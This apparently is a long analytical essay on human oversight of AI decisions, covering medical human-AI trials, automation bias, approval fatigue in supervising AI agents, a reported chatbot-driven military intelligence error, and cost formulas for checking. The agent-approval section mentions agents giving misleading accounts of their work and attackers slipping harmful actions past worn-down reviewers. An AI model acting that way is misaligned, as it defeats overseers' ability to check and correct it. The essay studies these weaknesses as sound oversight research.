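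*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes counts of right and wrong answers from seven medical studies. In one of these, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel, first alone and then again after seeing the answer of a working AI tool. Their first judgements were wrong 14% of the time when the tool was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Both were wrong in 13% of cases, about twice as many as if their errors had been independent (a correlation of about 0.36). The endoscopists had not yet seen the tool's answer, so the most likely explanation is that some clips were hard for both. Remote assistance for driverless cars may have the same weakness, since glare that causes errors in a car's software can also mislead an agent watching its video.

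Using a second AI system as the checker doesn't remove the problem. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

Correlated failure is another reason good machines are hard to improve by checking. If developers remove the easy errors first, the remaining errors will be on hard cases, and checkers will probably miss a larger share of them. For the same reason, a company that tests its checkers by planting obvious errors will underestimate m.

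### When the machine changes how people look

The difficulty theory assumes that each party works as well as it would alone. A study of breast screening suggests that this assumption can fail. In the study, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and a trained reader then decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. The tool was meant only to draw attention to things the reader might overlook, and its makers discouraged people from using it for diagnosis. If readers examined the X-rays as carefully as ever and then also looked at the marks, the tool might not help them find a cancer, but it shouldn't make them miss one.

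Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the X-rays of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, together with the tool's output. The team deliberately chose cases so that the tool failed on at least half of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. The readers recognised only 52% of the cancers, which surprised the team. The cases might have been hard, so the team showed the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the tool's output. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the tool had failed to mark. Perhaps the readers who had the tool took a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

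The evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because the team thought of the comparison only after seeing the first results and so could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The study also doesn't show that the tool did harm in ordinary screening, where it missed a much smaller share of cancers. But if the explanation is right, nobody can estimate m by testing how many cancers a reader misses when working alone. An average might not reveal the problem either, since a tool can help with some decisions and hinder others. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues argue that common methods of assessment may miss such effects. They developed another method to look for them in an earlier trial with 50 readers and 180 sets of X-rays.

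### People and AI compared with either alone

Many studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. This is the right comparison for a hospital that relies on doctors and is thinking of buying an AI tool. But a hospital that already has the tool and wants to know whether a doctor should review its output needs a study that compares doctors using the tool with the tool alone. The two comparisons often give opposite results.

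*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

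The average combines opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46, where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same kind of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
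|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |

With the birds, people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers per 100 than they spoiled, but with the hotel reviews they spoiled four more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. Their explanation fits the pattern, although they did not test it directly.

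Nearly all of those studies predate the wide use of chatbots, so the result may no longer hold. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and calculate. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. It falls to 0.20 without the experiments that the team identified as outliers.

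This review has a correlated-failure problem too. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and a Claude model rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The Claude model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to accept, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data it checked. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families could still make similar errors. They also checked samples of 30 papers themselves, which they call a sanity check.

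*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is an exception to the average. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve, so they were not merely copying its answers. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors for people to correct. Researchers can also combine separate human and AI judgements by formula, with no one reviewing either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tried this on 1,886 items, including factual questions and deception detection, and the basic version of the method gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone.

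### Seven medical studies

Averages of this kind combine the errors that people miss with the correct answers that they spoil. The counts that Campagner and colleagues published make it possible to separate the two. In all seven studies, clinicians gave an answer, saw the machine's answer and then gave a final one. The table shows the share of wrong answers at each stage, along with m and f, calculated from the counts.

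| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | m | f | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Growths in the bowel | 23% | 27% | 58% | 5% | 20% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 17% | 20% | 37% | 10% | 16% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 22% | 19% | 61% | 10% | 20% |
| Knee MRI scans | 24% | 20% | 34% | 20% | 23% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 41% | 30% | 71% | 17% | 34% |
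| Bleeding risk in the gut | 27% | 17% | 51% | 16% | 22% |

In the top three studies, clinicians working with the machine did better than either alone, and the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the machine. In the other four, the machine did better alone than with clinicians.

An organisation that judges its checkers only by the share of errors they catch can prefer the wrong group. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two thirds of the machine's errors, while the endoscopists who judged growths in the bowel corrected only 42%. But the radiologists also changed one in five of the machine's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with one in 18 for the endoscopists. As a result, the radiologists made the machine's results worse, while the endoscopists improved them.

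In the knee study, radiologists gave a wrong final answer in 249 cases where the machine was right. In 238 of these, the radiologist had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the machine's. In the other 11, the radiologist had agreed with the machine but then switched to a wrong answer.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four unsuccessful studies as examples of a "dominance trap", in which a much better machine discourages people from correcting it. But their counts fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that clinicians overruled the machine too often. In all four studies, clinicians who disagreed with the machine and stuck to their own answer were wrong more often than they were right.

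Five of the seven studies, including the one on knee scans, used a simulated machine. Simulated errors may not fall on the cases people find hard, so real tools could be more difficult to check than simulated ones.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Two radiologists normally read every woman's X-rays. Lund University explains that in the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

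The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. The readers had missed some of these. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 105,934 women and that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did no worse. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, the AI group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group than the 73.8% that epocrates reports for standard reading. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

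So m could fall without f rising. This result and the 2004 study's do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies tested different things. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases on which an older, less accurate tool had failed, whereas MASAI used ordinary patients. A second radiologist is also expensive and may struggle with the same cancers as the first, so replacing some of that work with software need not lose much.

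MASAI is good evidence that AI makes radiologists' decisions more reliable, but it can't show whether adding a radiologist makes the AI's decisions more reliable, because it had no group in which the software read the X-rays alone.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tried to keep human and machine judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A low risk score from the AI therefore could not have made them less careful. If the score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than the usual two radiologists alone.

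### When the machine checks the person

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual arrangement by having AI check the clinician's work. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* compares it to traffic lights. Green means the AI found no problem, yellow offers guidance on a small one, and red warns of a critical one. The officer can ignore them. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, was about to treat a feverish baby for a cold when the tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart. She heard a whoosh that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect, and told NPR that she would otherwise have missed it.

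An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits, published by OpenAI and Penda Health in 2025, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, Devex reports. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients benefited. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's report of a "23% decrease" refers to this adjusted figure, which was not statistically significant.

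The officers' work did improve. A panel of doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the notes of officers who had the AI as more comprehensive, and their diagnoses and treatment plans as more often appropriate.

Better decisions may have had little effect on the results because most patients at such clinics recover whatever the officer does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

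The trial also shows that the officers often failed to make full use of the machine's warnings, though the warnings were mostly good. An error is corrected only if the machine flags it and the person then acts. If, hypothetically, a machine flagged 80% of errors and people acted on half of the warnings, 60% of the errors would remain. In Nairobi, the panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%.

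This arrangement is unlikely to spoil good decisions, because bad alerts are rare and the officer can reject them. But like MASAI, the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. GPT-4o also depended on the officer to examine the patient and type the notes, so it could not have replaced the officer as it stood.

### What the helpful arrangements have in common

People improve a machine's decisions most reliably when they are better at the task, or at least better on the cases where their decisions differ from the machine's. A person can be better on those cases without being more accurate overall, for instance by having information that the machine lacks. Someone who sees only the machine's inputs and interprets them less well than the machine does can add little.

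It also helps if people can tell which outputs to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, people working with the AI more often did better than either they or the AI did alone. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA would therefore be hard to check, since their confidence has become no better at separating successes from failures.

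Practice may matter too, if people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. When people got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. Explanations may do little more than persuade people if they never learn when the AI is wrong.

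This is a fair objection to the discouraging average, but it rests on comparing different experiments, none of which varied feedback alone. Many workplaces also resemble the experiments without feedback. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer until the next screening, and a clerk who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

Dividing a task between a person and a machine may improve reliability more than having the person repeat the machine's work. In the 2024 review, only three of the more than 100 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a firm result. *AutoAnalysis* included more such studies and found that Vaccaro and colleagues' measure of joint performance was higher when people and AI handled different parts. It presents this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because the studies also differed in other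 ways. MASAI similarly divided the work by reserving double reading for the riskiest scans. A system can go further by giving people only its hard cases. This prevents people from introducing errors into the easy cases, but it leaves them with the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

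## Why do people miss the machine's errors?

A checker may miss a machine's error because they barely looked at the case, because they looked but could not see that the output was wrong, or because they had the right answer and abandoned it. The miss rate in the joint error formula combines these causes, although they need different remedies. Telling clerks to slow down may help those who skim, but it won't help those who lack the documents needed to spot the mistake.

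Writers often call all of this automation bias, but the term strictly means the tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The table separates it from five other explanations.

| Explanation | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The machine's answer replaces the person's own search | People search differently once they have the machine's answer |
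| Reduced monitoring | A long run of good performance leads people to watch less | Misses increase with the length of the run |
| Anchoring | The first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it | Misses fall when people commit to an answer first |
| Rarity | People so seldom meet an error that they stop expecting one | Misses increase as errors become rarer |
| Lack of time or information | The person has no means of checking | Misses fall when people get more time or an independent source |
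| Self-doubt | The person reaches the right answer, then defers | People drop right answers, and lose confidence without losing skill |

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Wrong advice can strongly affect even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still dropped from 82% to 46%.

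Ten correct suggestions were weak grounds for confidence. They are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, using the exact form of the calculation behind the 3/n rule, and the rate in the remaining cases was 30%. But the experiment doesn't show how much the good start mattered, because every group had one.

The radiologists' deference may have had little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez cites another experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that result holds generally, much of what people call automation bias is an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

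A study that tracked readers' eyes provides better evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, and their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This supports Alberdi and colleagues' suspicion that readers take a missing mark as a sign that there is no cancer. The study also avoids the main weakness of their 2004 comparison, since the same people read the cases both ways. But it had only ten readers, and its cases contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would.

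### A machine that gets steadily worse

The machine in those experiments was wrong occasionally. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a machine breaking down. The researchers told 48 participants that an AI system had classified heart sounds with 96% accuracy in validation tests. Each participant judged 40 recordings, in four blocks of ten, as normal or abnormal. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

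Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to prevent anchoring.

The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have overridden some correct recommendations. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than people did before seeing its recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each wrong final answer was a missed error, and the miss rate was 42%.

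Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, participants who had done this were right 52% of the time, about what chance would give, while those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The difference is about one heart sound per person and, when calculated from the published averages, falls just short of statistical significance. The study is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but reasonable evidence that it brought no large benefit here.

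Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. In a block where the system was never right, average trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, the neutral point on a scale from 1 to 5.

Lack of time is an unlikely cause, because participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and had no patients waiting. Anchoring on the AI's answer cannot easily explain the errors of people who answered before they saw it. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the others, despite the mismatched pictures, so their final answers got worse because they abandoned correct first answers. Their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly excellent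 machine doubted themselves instead of the machine.

Such deference can be rational in a single case. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time alone (an invented figure), believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two err independently. On these assumptions, the AI will be right and the participant wrong in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25), and the reverse will happen in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). So when they disagree, the AI is right 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time, and the participant should defer to it.

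But if the AI were as good as advertised, the same participant should expect to disagree with it in only 27% of cases. In the last block they would disagree in about 75%. With an AI as good as advertised, seven or more disagreements in ten cases would happen less than 1% of the time. Anyone who kept count would have had strong grounds for suspicion, even without learning any correct answers. Perhaps people judged each case separately and never added up the disagreements.

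The study has several limitations. Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors, so the finding that experience made no difference doesn't prove much. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Half of the recordings were abnormal, and participants knew almost nothing else about the patient. A real malfunction would probably be subtler than one that ends in 100% errors, which could make it harder to notice, although a doctor at the bedside also has more information.

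### When the results seem to confirm the error

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback helps people recognise a bad machine, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. In the first, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

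The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the false labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To detect the error, a physician would have to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label. But the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

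The experiment was artificial because the physicians knew only the patients' labels and had little reason to reject them at the start. Still, it suggests that feedback may not always make people better checkers. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment learned only what happened after they had acted, which is all that many real doctors ever learn, whereas people in the experiments that Berger and colleagues singled out learned which answers were correct. A more sceptical attitude might not have helped the physicians either, since neither their general opinion of AI nor how reliable they thought this system was had a measurable effect on how they gave out the drug.

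### Why one remedy worked and others did not

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the six suggestions, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course therefore did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

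*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging result from a very similar set-up. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

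The cues helped but judging first did not, most likely because only the cues brought new information. A participant in the heart-sound study who judged first ended up with their own opinion, the AI's opinion and an accuracy figure that was no longer true. A red light on a particular case helps someone decide which opinion to drop, but none of these does. The tasks also differed, since a reader can find a flaw in a written diagnosis but not in the single word "abnormal". The nudge trial changed both cues at once, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. The benchmark figure alone seems unlikely to have helped, since Schlicker and colleagues suspect that quoting 96% accuracy made their own participants too trusting.

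The traffic light might work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and three other models could probably spot a planted error more easily than one that language models tend to share. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green, which would give the physician another reason to accept a wrong answer.

None of these remedies would do much about a gradual decline, which shows up only across many cases. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Its users had not recognised how poor it was, since a doctor sees one alert at a time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such problems,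 with tools that track performance across all patients.

### Approving what AI agents do

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before they run a command, change a file or spend money. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that after many requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment, but it explains why supervising an agent is hard. Users have to check the agent while trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, written reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and its account of its own work may be misleading. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper adds that long use of AI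 can erode the skills that checking requires, and that careless approvals could do lasting damage if developers use them to train later models.

An approval may fail to catch an error for several of the reasons in the table at once. A user who clicks "yes" for the 80th time in an afternoon may have stopped reading the requests, and fewer of them would help. Another user may read every request but be unable to tell whether a command is safe without knowing what the agent did ten steps earlier. That user needs better information.

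AI companies acknowledge the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for asking people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or presenting harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries. The companies know their users' habits well, but they benefit commercially from agents that interrupt less, so their statements can't replace data.

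Even good usage data would need careful interpretation. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect checker will approve 99% of requests, and someone who never reads them will approve 100%. Only an independent review of the decisions would measure the miss rate, as with the benefit clerk.

### The intelligence report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN described a chatbot's mistake that got past several people. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

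*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put this conclusion into the usual format for intelligence reports. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the vessel. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the boarding.

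All of these accounts go back to CNN's story, which relies on four anonymous sources. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, two said that military aircraft were already in the air, and one said that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately comment. The outline of the story is therefore credible but unconfirmed.

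In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the published details don't show whether the analyst trusted the chatbot too much, was in a hurry or had no way to check the cargo. The term fits the commanders less well. They received a document that looked like any other intelligence report, so they may not have known they were relying on automated advice. They lacked information, and the second use of AI made this worse because the standard format hid where the central claim had come from.

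Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or pass on their uncertainty. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data come from. If so, requiring every report to state which of its claims came from a chatbot and what evidence supports them would achieve more than telling commanders to be more vigilant. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. Nobody can estimate how often these errors happen without knowing how many reports analysts write with AI.

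### When inattention is reasonable

Missing an error need not be a lapse. If a machine is nearly always right and checking takes effort, it can be sensible not to check. Let p again be the machine's error rate and m the miss rate, here for a careful check. Let L be the cost of an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile only if:

p(1 − m)L > c

Suppose a careful check of a benefit claim takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error later takes 20 hours to fix. Checking saves time if the software is wrong in more than about 1.4% of claims. If it is wrong in 0.1%, the clerk will spend 167 hours checking 1,000 claims to save 12 hours. Checking is even less worthwhile if the clerk also wrongly changes some correct decisions.

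Some laboratory evidence fits this account. Parasuraman and Riley described experiments in which people monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks. The participants noticed fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only job, they noticed nearly all of the failures, which suggests that they missed them because their attention was on the other tasks. This is also the clearest evidence that reduced monitoring is a separate cause.

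Rarity also has an effect that this reasoning doesn't cover. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when searching is their only task. We can't tell from the medical experiments how large this effect is for AI errors, because errors were common in them. The machine was wrong in 30% of the main cases in the Dratsch study and in half of the heart-sound cases. A low error rate therefore can't excuse the misses in those studies. At most, it was reasonable for the participants to believe what the researchers had led them to expect.

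The argument for inattention holds only if people know the machine's current error rate, and someone who has stopped checking won't notice if it rises. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile for what they reveal about the machine, even if the benefit to the decision being checked seldom justifies the effort.

It also depends on how much harm an error does, and that harm rarely falls on the checker. A clerk who skips the check saves ten minutes, while the claimant may lose a month's income. In military decisions, L can be enormous. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as bombing targets, despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. With that error rate and those stakes, checking is justified at any plausible value of c.

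Finally, other people may be relying on the check. If the analyst had decided that chatbots were reliable enough to go unverified, the commanders would still have assumed that the analyst had verified the report. One person's reasonable decision not to check can therefore mislead everyone who later uses the work. An organisation with good reason to let its staff stop checking should record their approvals as unchecked, so that nobody else relies on them.

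## When should a machine's decision stand, be checked or be overridden?

The clerk in the last section weighed the cost of a check only against the errors it would prevent. A full comparison also has to count the correct decisions that the checker spoils. Keep p for the machine's error rate, m for the miss rate, f for the false override rate, c for the cost of a check and L for the loss from a wrong output that takes effect. Let H be the harm from a false override. Checking pays if:

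p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)fH

The first example is a low-stakes case with invented figures. A council's software forwards emails to departments and sends 2% of them to the wrong one. Each mistake wastes ten minutes, whether the software or a clerk makes it. A clerk takes 30 seconds to check an email, catches 80% of the software's errors and misdirects 0.5% of the emails it got right. For every 1,000 emails, checking takes 500 minutes, saves 160 and wastes another 49 through new mistakes. Even a perfect clerk would spend 500 minutes to save 200, so the council should let the software's decisions stand.

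Suppose a hospital's software calculates drug doses and gets 0.2% of them wrong, and each wrong dose does $50,000 of harm. A pharmacist's check costs $5 and catches 80% of the errors. If the pharmacist also changes 0.1% of the correct doses to wrong ones, 1,000 checks will prevent $80,000 of harm, cost $5,000 and cause about $50,000 of new harm, so the hospital gains about $25,000. If the pharmacist changes 0.2% of the correct doses to wrong ones, the hospital loses about $25,000. The price of the check hardly matters when errors do this much harm. Whether the check is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how many errors the pharmacist corrects and how many the pharmacist introduces, as in the joint error formula.

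The hospital can improve that balance by having the pharmacist phone the doctor before changing a dose. If an unnecessary call costs $20, the pharmacist's mistaken doubts will cost about $20 per 1,000 doses instead of $50,000. Checking is then clearly worthwhile, even with a nervous pharmacist.

Once someone has looked at a case, they still have to decide whether to override. Let q be the probability that the machine is wrong in this case, given everything the person knows. If there are only two options, overriding has the lower expected loss when:

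q > H/(H + L)

When both mistakes are equally harmful, the person should override the machine only if it is more likely wrong than right. When one is more harmful, the threshold can be far from 50%. In Austin, the car could drive on or wait for the school bus. Suppose waiting unnecessarily costs $1, and passing the bus while children are boarding costs $10,000 on average, given the small chance of hitting a child. The car should wait unless the chance that children are still boarding is below about one in 10,000. If that chance was 50% before the answer, a "No" from an agent who is wrong one time in 100 lowers it only to 1%, so on these figures the car should have waited anyway.

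### Compared with what?

A machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with what would happen without the machine. A passenger who doesn't take a robotaxi may drive home tired, and a clinic that switches off its diagnostic software may have no senior doctor to consult instead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses as its baseline whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, as do the reviews of people working with AI.

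Whether a person and a machine together can be more accurate than the better of the two alone depends on the kind of error the machine makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones. If nothing about a case indicates whether the machine is wrong, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is right more often.

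Some people reject this comparison for certain decisions. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that letting machines decide to kill may be wrong in principle, in which case no level of technical competence could justify it. The usual argument is that people who face death or prison are owed a decision by someone who understands what that means and can respond to what they say.

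This position doesn't depend on accuracy, so better accuracy figures can't refute it. But the figures do show the harm it can cause. If a court's software wrongly detains one defendant in 100 and its judges wrongly detain two, insisting on judges means ten more wrongful detentions per 1,000 defendants, and those people also have a claim to fair treatment. An official who approves every output without reading the file doesn't satisfy the position, because the defendant still gets none of what they are owed under it.

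### What an alarm is worth

Applying the override rule requires q, which people often estimate badly because they forget how rare the thing they are looking for is. When faults are rare, false alarms outnumber true ones, as with the alarms that operators learn to ignore. If one case in 1,000 is faulty, an alarm that catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of fault-free cases is right only about 9% of the times it goes off.

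Working in odds makes it easy to add further evidence. Before the alarm, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as likely to go off in a faulty case as in a fault-free one, so the odds become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. If a second, equally accurate alarm that fails independently also goes off, it multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the chance of a fault to 91%. If the same glitch triggers both alarms, the second adds no evidence.

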